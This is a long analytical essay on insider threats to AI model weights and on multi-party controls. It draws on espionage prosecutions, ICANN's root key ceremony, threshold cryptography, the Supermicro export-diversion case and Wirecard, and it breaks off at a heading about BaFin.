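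The company could then quietly move her to work that is useless to the man with the passport, so that she can truthfully tell him she no longer has access. It cannot protect her parents and should not claim that it can. Protecting the weights also conflicts with protecting her career. The safest response for the company is to remove her access, but if that looks like punishment, other employees are likely to keep quiet when they are approached. Full pay and a written route back to her old work would help. The three prosecutions don't support any of these suggestions, because they provide no evidence about employees who reported an approach and were never charged.

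### Monitoring and what follows an alert

All three companies eventually noticed suspicious activity, and their responses mattered as much as the detection. Twitter confronted Alzabarah, and he left the country. Google questioned Ding and accepted his written assurance, then had to search his history again a few weeks later. OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September but did not fire Alfozan until agents arrested him on 9 October, which left time to collect the CCTV footage and the bag. Waiting is risky if the suspect can still reach model weights, so a company needs to be able to restrict his access without alerting him.

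In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and adds that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Former intelligence officers should know how a recruiter cultivates a source and how to run an inquiry without alarming the suspect. They may also make foreign-born colleagues less willing to report an approach by a foreign state, particularly if the same team offers help and investigates suspects. There is no public evidence yet on whether the hires have prevented anything.

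### Narrower access

These cases most strongly support limiting what each employee can see, because that works whether the motive is money, ambition or fear. Ding's lawyers told the jury how many Google employees and contractors could open the documents, which unintentionally supported the case for such limits. At OpenAI, where some employees had long warned about security, anyone with access to the main code repository could see the details of many unrelated projects, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. The repository's size once offered some protection, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work and its model weights elsewhere under strict controls, and that it has restricted access further.

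The AI assistants that companies give their staff should likewise retrieve only what the person asking needs for their job. If Alfozan did ask Codex for internal background on the Saudi meetings, he was using a search tool that could save a spy weeks of reading. Restricting retrieval would not have stopped a microphone behind a television from recording what executives said aloud, and only a physical search is likely to find such a device.

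Twitter could also have required a second employee to approve each look at a user's private details. Alzabarah would then have needed a colleague's approval for each of the thousands of accounts he accessed. But Saudi officials allegedly recruited two people at Twitter in about a year. Although there is no sign that the two worked together, a state able to recruit both could have had one request access and the other approve it.

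## Splitting a key among several people: the internet's root key

Recruiting two insiders is not enough if a third person has to agree, and the third is harder to recruit if they have a different employer and live in another country. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses, has used this principle since 2010 to protect the most important signing key of the domain name system. It also publishes an unusually full record of how this works.

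The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, so that a computer can check whether anyone has altered the answer on the way. The root's signature confirms the key of .org, and .org's signature confirms the key of example.org. Resolvers, the machines that look up names for users, store the root's public key in advance as the starting point for these checks. Someone who could misuse the matching secret key and intercept traffic could pass off forged addresses as genuine.

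ICANN manages the root key through an affiliate called PTI, which publishes under the older name IANA. About four times a year, PTI uses the key to sign a set of working keys, as IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains. Verisign, an American company, then uses the working keys to sign the root's records for the next three months.

### Three cards out of seven

PTI normally alternates between a site in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and a full replica in Culpeper, Virginia. Filip, an outside participant, describes the layers of protection in his slides as a ceremony room, a safe room, the safes and finally the deposit boxes. One safe holds the HSMs that contain the key, and the other holds the smart cards that activate them, locked in deposit boxes.

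Each site has seven Crypto Officers, volunteers from the internet's technical community who each hold a key to a deposit box. At least three must attend. According to the hosting company Stackscale, staff open the safes, and each officer then unlocks a box with the ceremony administrator, because every box needs two keys. The officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires enough officers to stay in the room while the HSM is active.

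Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign may be an officer. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the Culpeper officers under Australia, Sweden, the Czech Republic, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. The seven El Segundo officers also come from seven different countries, none of them the United States. An intelligence service that wanted to recruit three officers at one site would therefore have to do so in three countries, and its recruits would have to misuse the key on video. PTI also publishes scripts, logs, photographs and independent audit reports, collected in IANA's *DNSSEC Information*.

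Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which PTI publishes in its policy, so the PIN doesn't stop anyone who has the cards. Security depends instead on the boxes, safes, cameras and witnesses.

### What an HSM can and cannot refuse

PTI's HSMs have to meet a demanding US government standard for tamper resistance. The root key can leave them only in encrypted form, for backup or for transport between the two sites. A thief who obtained three cards could use the key for as long as he had the machine, but should not be able to take away a readable copy.

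Once three valid cards are inserted, the HSM carries out the commands it is given. IANA's policy allows staff to use the key only to sign the root's set of keys or to prove that they possess it, and requires them to check that the working keys come from Verisign. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or, normally, expire more than 180 days ahead, which limits how long a bad one would be useful. But an HSM cannot detect that Verisign's representative is an impostor, or that three officers came because someone is holding their children hostage.

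The ceremony relies on people to notice problems. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, officers are expected to witness the ceremony, give feedback during it and vouch for it to the wider community afterwards. An officer who sees something wrong can object in front of an auditor and a camera, but probably won't if they are under threat, and the recording may show nothing unusual.

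The ceremony also does not cover the daily signing, which Verisign does. A Verisign insider who misused a working key could forge root records without involving any of the 14 officers. Verisign has its own procedures against this, but they do not require three outsiders to be present each time it signs.

### Rebuilding a key and signing without rebuilding it

PTI keeps backups of the root key in case its HSMs fail. It encrypts each backup with another key, then divides that second key into seven shares, any five of which can restore it. Seven more volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, keep the shares and must prove every year that they still have them. To recover the root key, five holders acting together would also need a backup from one of the sites.

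The standard way to divide a secret like this is Shamir's secret sharing. With a threshold of two, meaning that any two shares are enough to recover the secret, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Suppose the secret is 5 and the line is f(x) = 5 + 3x. Three holders would get f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. Holders 1 and 3 can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step and trace it back to 5. Holder 1 alone can't find the secret, because a line through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

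For a threshold of k, the dealer chooses a random curve whose highest power of x is k − 1:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here s is the secret, and holder i receives f(i). Any k points determine the curve and therefore s. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so k − 1 shares reveal nothing about the secret.

The drawback is that the holders have to rebuild the secret to use it, which briefly puts the whole secret on one machine. Whoever controls that machine may be able to keep a copy and later use it without anyone's permission. PTI reduces this risk by restoring the encrypting key inside an HSM.

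Threshold signing avoids the problem by never putting the key together. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature on one particular message, and anyone can combine the parts. The root key is an RSA key, for which a signature on a message m is essentially mᵈ modulo a large number, where d is the secret. If three people hold d₁, d₂ and d₃, which add up to d, they can compute m to the power of their own share separately and multiply the results:

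mᵈ¹ × mᵈ² × mᵈ³ = mᵈ

This simple version needs all three people. Versions in which any k of n holders can sign use more complicated mathematics but also keep the shares apart. Each holder can inspect the message and refuse to sign it, an advantage over approving the release of a key that can then sign anything.

PTI's routine signing uses a simpler arrangement than either of these. The complete key is already inside the HSM, and "three of seven" means that the HSM requires any three of the seven cards before it will work. The protection depends on the HSM enforcing this rule and on the locks around the cards.

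### The odds of three bad holders

Suppose each of n holders has the same probability p of being corrupt, and that one holder's corruption makes no other's more likely. The probability that at least k of them are corrupt is

P = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. With k = 3, n = 7 and p = 0.05, the probabilities of exactly none, one and two corrupt holders are about 69.8%, 25.7% and 4.1%. That leaves 0.4% for three or more. A single holder would have been corrupt 5% of the time, so splitting the control makes failure about 13 times less likely.

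If there is also a 2% chance that a common cause captures all seven at once, the total becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0038, or about 2.4%. More than four-fifths of that risk comes from the common cause, so requiring more signatures barely reduces the total.

Splitting control also creates the opposite risk. If five of the seven holders are ill, stranded or unwilling, the remaining two can't use the key. The table also assumes that each holder has an independent 10% chance of being absent. All the inputs are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured how often key holders are corrupt.

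| Rule | Enough holders corrupt | Same, with a 2% common cause | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 19% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Requiring five people instead of three nearly eliminates independent corruption but makes a blockage more than 100 times as likely. That is tolerable for PTI's recovery shares, which it should hardly ever need, but would be a nuisance for a procedure done four times a year. The ability to block can also be useful, because five officers who thought an order was abusive could refuse to come.

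### A broken safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault that prevented them from opening one of the safes. Davies, who heads PTI, announced that it was postponing the ceremony (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). PTI said the safe's contents were secure and DNSSEC would continue without interruption (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). It also had the option of moving the ceremony to Culpeper. Repairs began on Friday 14 February, and by late Saturday Davies reported that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020). The ceremony took place on the 16th, four days late.

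The delay did little harm because PTI signs months in advance and the next working keys were not needed until April. But it showed that a safe built to resist theft can also lock out the people authorized to open it.

The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, because border closures and lockdowns affected officers everywhere at once. The signatures from February would expire at the end of June. Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name industry, explained that without another ceremony, DNSSEC checks would start failing in July, and networks that checked signatures might be unable to reach signed domains.

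PTI moved the April ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, where it had staff nearby. Four outside representatives sent their deposit-box keys, and employees of ICANN and PTI stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN had also considered drilling out three of the boxes. InfoQ (2020) described a similar plan involving Californian staff and possibly a locksmith.

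They made enough signatures for nine months instead of three. PTI had revised its policy on 7 April, about two weeks before the ceremony, to cover making extra signatures in advance. The current version allows this only if PTI and Verisign both consent and their executives approve.

There is no sign that anyone misused the root key, and the officers sent their box keys voluntarily. But for one day ICANN and its affiliate controlled the building, the HSMs, the cards and the box keys, so the three cards used in the machine were no longer under the control of three independent people.

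The locksmith plan also showed that, even in an ordinary year, ICANN could get at the cards without the officers, because the officers hold keys to metal boxes in ICANN's facilities. Drilling would be hard to hide from the cameras, the auditors and the officers, who would find the damage at the next ceremony. The three-of-seven rule therefore mostly ensures that people would find out if ICANN bypassed the officers. Both facilities are also in the United States, where a court could order ICANN to open the boxes, whatever country the officers live in.

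### The key change of October 2026

ICANN has now replaced the root key for only the second time. The new key, generated in April 2024, took over at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN said the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

The publicly known failures were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers stopped finding signed domains, which left email undelivered, and a router owner whose device had only the old key. Before the change, ICANN had found that more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had accepted the new key.

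PTI will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and plans to delete it in April. The process has been slow, partly by design. Resolvers that update automatically must see a new key for 30 days before they trust it, and ICANN first published this one 21 months before the switch. PTI had also generated a successor in 2023 but had to start again in 2024 because it was changing to new HSMs.

ICANN could presumably replace the key faster in an emergency, but more machines would be left with the wrong key. A maker of AI chips that had to replace a stolen firmware key would face the same choice.

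### Two approvers with the same employer

Two-person approval at an AI developer looks like a small version of the root ceremony. It should stop a lone thief and catch some honest mistakes. It also forces anyone planning something improper to tell a colleague, who may report it.

However, the approvers normally have the same employer and often the same manager. A chief executive who wants to send a copy of the weights to a business partner without telling the board can tell one engineer to make the request and another to approve it, and say it is urgent and confidential. If the second engineer refuses, she can ask someone more obliging. With the invented figures above, a 2-of-2 rule has a 0.25% chance of failing through independent corruption, but that is a poor guide to the overall risk if the chance of an improper instruction from management is several per cent.

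A company that adds eligible approvers for convenience may also weaken the control without noticing. If any two of 50 engineers can authorise an export, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 9%. With five eligible engineers, it is about 0.1%. The two would still have to find each other, but an intelligence service that had recruited both could introduce them.

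One remedy is to make one of the approvers someone the executives cannot dismiss, such as an auditor or a person answerable only to the board. Developers can reasonably object that an outsider would learn confidential plans, might be unavailable during an emergency and would be one more person for a spy to recruit. A developer may also load weights onto new machines every day, whereas PTI's policy is to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice.

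An outside approver therefore makes most sense for rare and drastic actions, such as sending weights outside the company, switching off logging or replacing a master signing key. Daily loading of weights could rely on software that releases them only to chips with a valid attestation. Somebody still has to maintain the list of valid chips and software, but it changes rarely enough that each change could require an outsider's approval.

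### Do cloud executives count as insiders?

Approvals inside an AI company do not bind the owner of the building where its models run. Anthropic runs its models on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI. After Anthropic amended its security policy in May 2025, a critic publicly accused it of breaking that policy by giving its model weights too little protection against executives at these companies. An Anthropic employee disagreed.

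The critic started from the policy's list of attackers. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, including those by "corporate espionage teams". An executive at a cloud provider could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The critic thought an attempt unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year. But Anthropic had promised to withstand this whole class of attacker, including those unlikely to try.

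The employee replied that Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined them as insiders who have continuing access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Read literally, that definition could include a cloud provider's staff. The employee also argued that the main danger from models of that generation came from individuals and small terrorist groups, and that the standard only needed to keep out most opportunistic attackers.

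The critic and the people the critic had asked took "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. The definition is based on access to systems, which supports the employee's reading, but the list of attackers refers to "internal employees", which supports the critic's.

The employee then narrowed the exclusion, saying they had understood it to mean people authorised to access the weights. They said Anthropic's promise did cover protection against data-centre staff who could reach the machines without that authorisation. The employee had the impression that the company was well protected against such staff, but did not know every detail. The critic answered that this revived the original complaint, because most cloud executives presumably have no authorisation to access the weights, so on this reading Anthropic had promised to keep them out.

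After that, the dispute was mostly about hardware. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such hardware, and that a moderately skilled team could probably extract the weights. Others doubted that a provider would try, since one caught stealing from a customer would face prosecution and lose its other customers' trust. That makes an attempt less likely, but doesn't affect whether Anthropic would withstand one.

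The critic has the better argument about the promise, at least under the employee's narrower reading. Neither of them could tell from public information whether Anthropic was keeping it. A design review is useful evidence about employees who try to log in, but less useful about engineers who have a server open on a bench. A better test would be for Anthropic to hire a team to physically attack the same kind of machine and have someone independent publish the result.

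The employee promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, but the main text of the version in force since July 2026 is still unclear about which cloud staff Anthropic's promise covers.

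## Executives accused of deceiving inspectors: the Supermicro case

An independent inspector can help when two approvers answer to the same boss, but still relies on other people for the paperwork, the address and access to the warehouse. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) of helping to give false evidence to his own company's compliance staff and to the US government.

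Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China by requiring exporters to have a licence. A manufacturer selling to a company in Southeast Asia therefore has to find out whether the buyer will use the servers or pass them on.

### The charges, a guilty plea and a denial

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Supermicro director and its senior vice president for business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers that were really for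 customers in China. Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and Company-1 allegedly sent them on in unmarked boxes.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department gave a specific figure for diversion only for a few weeks in spring 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. Headlines, however, often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods.

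Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His four counts cover export controls, smuggling, defrauding the government and obstruction of justice, according to the Taiwanese report *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* (聯合新聞網). Chang has not appeared in court.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial is now due to start in March 2027 instead of November 2026. Rubenfeld reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026) that the delay came after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer said the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defence.

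Sun's guilty plea establishes his guilt but does not prove what Liaw knew or ordered. Neither side has disclosed whether Sun will cooperate. If he testifies, jurors will have to consider that he may still be hoping for leniency, because his sentencing is in September 2027, about six months after the trial is due to start.

Supermicro is not a defendant. *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls the alleged conduct a breach of the company's policies and an attempt to get around its controls. Charles Liang, its chief executive and another co-founder, has described the company as a victim.

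### Four checks and the people who supplied the evidence

Supermicro first had to approve the sales. Liaw ran business development, so the company would normally have relied on people like him to know whether a large customer was genuine. Prosecutors allege that he was helping to arrange the orders.

The next check was end-user documents, which identify who will actually use the equipment. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false documents naming Company-1. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which follows the indictment in detail, Supermicro's compliance team became concerned as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre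 space for everything it was buying.

A company audit should have checked the documents against the physical servers. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. During an audit in August 2025, a warehouse that Company-1 rented allegedly held non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. The American broadcaster KEYT also reports an allegation that one auditor was away enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for, and that Sun sent the auditor photos and videos instead.

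The last check came in December 2025, when officials from the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, went to verify the shipments. Prosecutors say that these officials too were shown some of the replicas, and that Sun lied to them. It is unclear whether the officials believed what they saw. Prosecutors later published surveillance images that they say show Sun and another broker with the replicas before the inspection.

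The same small group allegedly controlled the evidence for all four checks, so a lie that got past the first was likely to get past the rest. That made the group a common cause of failure, even though the inspectors worked for different organisations.

The table compares what each checker allegedly received with evidence that could have come from someone outside the group. The last column is inferred from the allegations, and some of that evidence might have been hard to get.

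| Check | What the checker allegedly received | Evidence from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Sales approval | Orders that Liaw and Chang had told Company-1 to place | Direct confirmation from the people who would use the computing power |
| End-user documents | False records naming Company-1 as the user, and false leases | Confirmation from landlords and electricity suppliers |
| Company audit | Replicas in a warehouse, and photos and videos for an absent auditor | Tests on servers that the auditor chose and switched on |
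| Commerce inspection | Some of the same replicas, and false statements | The same tests, plus customs and shipping records obtained directly |

### Switching on a server

A photograph or label can show only that an object looks like a server. To find out whether it is one, the inspector could choose a box, have someone connect the contents to power and run a test. If every server on display was a replica, one test would reveal this. Even if one in ten was fake, testing 20 at random would find at least one fake about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

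A working server could still be the wrong one, so the inspector should request a cryptographic signature from the chips inside and check it against the chipmaker's records. A printed serial number is much weaker evidence, because the label still matches the sales record if someone moves it to another server.

An auditor had reason to ask why the company was keeping thousands of servers in a warehouse when customers were competing for Nvidia's chips. If the answer was that the servers would be installed soon, the auditor could have called the data centre's owner to ask how much space and electricity the company had reserved.

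Nvidia's records may also show where chips have turned up, for example when someone asks for technical support. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro sued by shareholders over claims Nvidia executive’s wife knew* describes a possible example from a shareholder lawsuit. A former employee quoted in the lawsuit says a Supermicro executive had to leave after sending emails about chips whose serial numbers were linked to the diverted servers. Prosecutors have not charged the executive, and Supermicro says she left voluntarily and did not manage its relationship with Nvidia. The claim is second-hand and unproven, but investigators could check it against both companies' emails.

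### An auditor resigns and two reviews clear management

In 2024, the accounting firm EY abruptly resigned in the middle of its audit of Supermicro. EY had concerns about the company's internal controls, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Investors can infer from an auditor's resignation that something may be seriously wrong, but not where to look, and there is no sign that EY knew about the alleged smuggling.

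The board responded with a review of 11 export transactions, led by board member Susie Giordano. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of diverted products. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, points out that the alleged scheme was under way at the time.

Eleven transactions is a small sample. If one sale in 20 were improper, a random sample of that size would miss all the improper ones about 57% of the time. A larger sample might not have helped much, because the file for a diverted sale would presumably have contained the false end-user documents, and the reviewers needed evidence from outside the files to detect them.

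The review did find a problem with separation of duties. David Weigand was both chief financial officer (CFO) and chief compliance officer, so he was responsible for the company's finances and also for stopping profitable sales that might be illegal. The company blamed him for lapses that included failing to tell EY about a consulting arrangement with a former CFO. It promised to start looking for a new CFO "immediately" but did not replace him until October 2026, as Gerut reported in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (2026).

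Liaw had left the company before, during an internal investigation into its accounts. Supermicro paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle the regulator's charges over how it had recorded revenue. He returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, two months after the alleged diversion began. That history was a good reason for the board to have someone else check the customers he brought in, though it does not make him guilty.

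The board opened a second review after the arrests, this time with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. In August 2026 it reported no evidence that any "current member of senior management" had known of the alleged scheme. The finding did not cover Liaw, who had resigned in March. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*, the reviewers concluded that compliance staff had acted in good faith. The company dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development.

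The second review was broader than the first. It covered the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other customers, but the company published few details, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was. An analyst at the research firm Bernstein summed up the announcement for Gerut as "nothing to see here".

Authorities are still investigating, and US regulators have sent subpoenas and inquiries. In July, investigators in Taiwan detained four Supermicro employees for questioning. According to Mint's *What to know about Supermicro Computer*, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that the company had given only limited cooperation, which Supermicro disputes.

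### How a chip could prove its location

A chip could provide evidence that does not pass through the seller, using a method that builds on attestation. In attestation, the manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and keeps a record of the matching public key. A checker sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs and returns. A copied label cannot produce that signature, and a recording of an earlier reply would fail because the number is different every time.

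The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Suppose a trusted computer, called a landmark, sends the number and receives the answer t seconds later. The signal had to travel out and back, and nothing travels faster than light, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Each millisecond of delay therefore allows at most 150 kilometres. In practice the chip is usually closer than that, since signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables bend and the chip takes time to compute the signature.

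If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometres. It cannot be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is roughly 2,000 kilometres away. If the answer takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, so it could be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a congested network. The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need an answer within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out.

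The chip's user can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. As long as the key stays in the chip and the landmark can be trusted, cheating can only make the chip look farther away. Several landmarks in different places can narrow the area further.

Supermicro or the Commerce Department could have asked all the servers sold to Company-1 for replies without visiting the warehouse. None would have come from there, because the replicas had no keys.

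### What a location check cannot show

A missing reply would not have proved smuggling, because real servers still in their boxes cannot reply either. A regulator would need a rule, such as requiring every chip to reply at least once a month and inspecting any that did not. Some legitimate data centres would find it difficult to comply, particularly those that cut their machines off from the internet to protect model weights. They could install a landmark inside the building, but someone would have to make sure nobody moved it.

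The owner could also ship the server abroad the day after it replies, and the regulator would not find out until the next deadline. Shorter deadlines reduce this delay but cause more false alarms from power cuts and repairs.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and every chip there would correctly report that it was in Malaysia. Congress is considering separate limits on this kind of remote access.

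Someone with a laboratory and unlimited access to a chip might extract its key, as in the earlier dispute about cloud providers' hardware. They could then use the key to respond from somewhere other than where the chip is. This takes a lot of work if each chip has its own key and must be opened separately, but it may be worthwhile when a single server sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

In the Supermicro case, the most serious limitation of location checks is organisational. The compliance team had already noticed a problem and put shipments on hold. If Liaw and Chang could get a hold lifted, they might also have been able to explain away a list of chips that did not respond to location checks. The checks would have helped far more if the results had gone straight to the Commerce Department, or to someone else whom a Supermicro executive could not overrule.

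### Who would hold the keys

Each chip's own key should stay inside the chip. The key that the manufacturer uses to certify all its chips is more dangerous. Anyone who misused it could certify a chip that does not exist, and a computer in a Singapore office could then answer on behalf of a server in Shanghai.

Nvidia is the natural holder of this key for its own chips, and that arrangement would at least have kept the key away from Supermicro. But Nvidia also profits from sales, and its managers can be pressured or deceived like those of any other company. This is a good argument against letting any one executive authorise the key's use.

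The US government could hold the key instead. Foreign customers would probably like that even less, because a US agency could then vouch for or disown the machines their businesses depend on. Even if Nvidia held the key, a US court or agency might demand the location records.

A better arrangement would divide the work. Nvidia could keep the certifying key in HSMs under a threshold scheme, with at least one approver from outside the company. Separate organisations in several countries could run the landmarks and sign their own measurements, and the Commerce Department could accept a location only if, say, three of five agreed. This would cost more and involve more people who could leak the locations of data centres, but it would make it much harder for one company to fake the result.

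### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the main attempt to put such checks into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, days after the Supermicro arrests. That version does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and it lets the Commerce Department waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

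The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman notes that periodic on-site audits would count as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the people being inspected have time to move things. The allegations against Supermicro's former staff strongly support this, since replicas allegedly got past an announced audit. A bill that accepts announced audits as sufficient would leave that weakness in place.

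By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill with few changes, according to anonymous sources cited by Eastland. The act, which was not yet law, would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so its strength will depend mostly on which one the department chooses. The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which deals with Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries.

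The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, had opposed the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives privately reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

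Nvidia's later actions make the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain. On 30 November, it announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. It is still fair to object that the approach is untested, since software that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers. The requirement might also not have covered Company-1 if that company did not present itself as a neocloud.

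Industry leaders also doubt that tracking would end the illicit trade. Jacobs reports Nvidia's argument that diverted servers often don't stay useful for long because they get no official support or updates. That may make smuggling less attractive, but prosecutors allege that buyers in China were still willing to take half a billion dollars' worth of servers within a few weeks.

Another bill would pay people to report chip smuggling that doesn't show up in documents. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any fines resulting from their information and forbid employers to retaliate. The Commerce Department would have to open an investigation into any credible report within 60 days. If the Supermicro allegations are true, the people who handled the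 boxes at the warehouse could have told investigators more than the inspectors could see.

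## Who uncovered the fraud at Wirecard

An employee of Wirecard, a German payments company, told investigators about the fraud. It still took more than two years to become public, and for most of that time the company's auditor approved its accounts and the financial regulator sided with Wirecard against the press.

Wirecard joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed firms, in 2018. For a while the stock market valued it more highly than Deutsche Bank, according to Boursorama's *Scandale Wirecard : jugement attendu le 14 janvier*. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion, a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist, and it collapsed within days.

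### Money at the end of a long chain

Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence to process card payments, partner companies processed them and owed it a share of the fees. It called this third-party acquiring. The three main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. They contributed most of Wirecard's operating profit from 2016 to 2018, according to FinTech Futures' *KPMG’s Wirecard audit fails to verify payments processing profits*.

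A trustee, a firm that looks after money for someone else, supposedly kept the profits in escrow accounts in Asia rather than in Wirecard's own bank accounts. To check the money, an auditor therefore had to follow it from the merchant to the partner, the trustee and finally the bank. BTW Media points out that the arrangement was not suspicious in itself, but that each extra link made it more important to verify the whole chain and not just accept the balance at the end.

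### A lawyer in Singapore and the Financial Times

Pav Gill was Wirecard's senior lawyer in Asia. In early 2018 a colleague told him that a finance manager in the Singapore office was teaching staff to fake contracts, so that money moving in a circle would look like revenue. Gill brought in an outside law firm, which found signs of forgery. Managers at headquarters then took over the investigation, and Gill says the company forced him out later that year. His mother contacted journalists, and he gave the Financial Times a large collection of internal emails and documents.

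The newspaper had been publishing sceptical articles about Wirecard's accounts since 2015, but now it had evidence from inside the company. Its first report on Singapore, published on 30 January 2019, described inflated revenue, backdated contracts and circular payments.

The Singapore documents covered a small part of the group, so reporters needed evidence from people outside Wirecard to uncover the larger fraud. They got it by looking up the customers. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) recounts that the newspaper contacted 34 companies whose payments had supposedly gone through one of the partners. Some no longer existed, and others denied any connection with the partner. In October 2019 the newspaper reported that this partner and two other companies had accounted for about half of Wirecard's 2016 profit before interest, tax and depreciation.

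Phoning customers is a simple technique that anyone with the list could have used. It worked because the customers had no reason to support Wirecard's story.

### BaFin investigates the journalists

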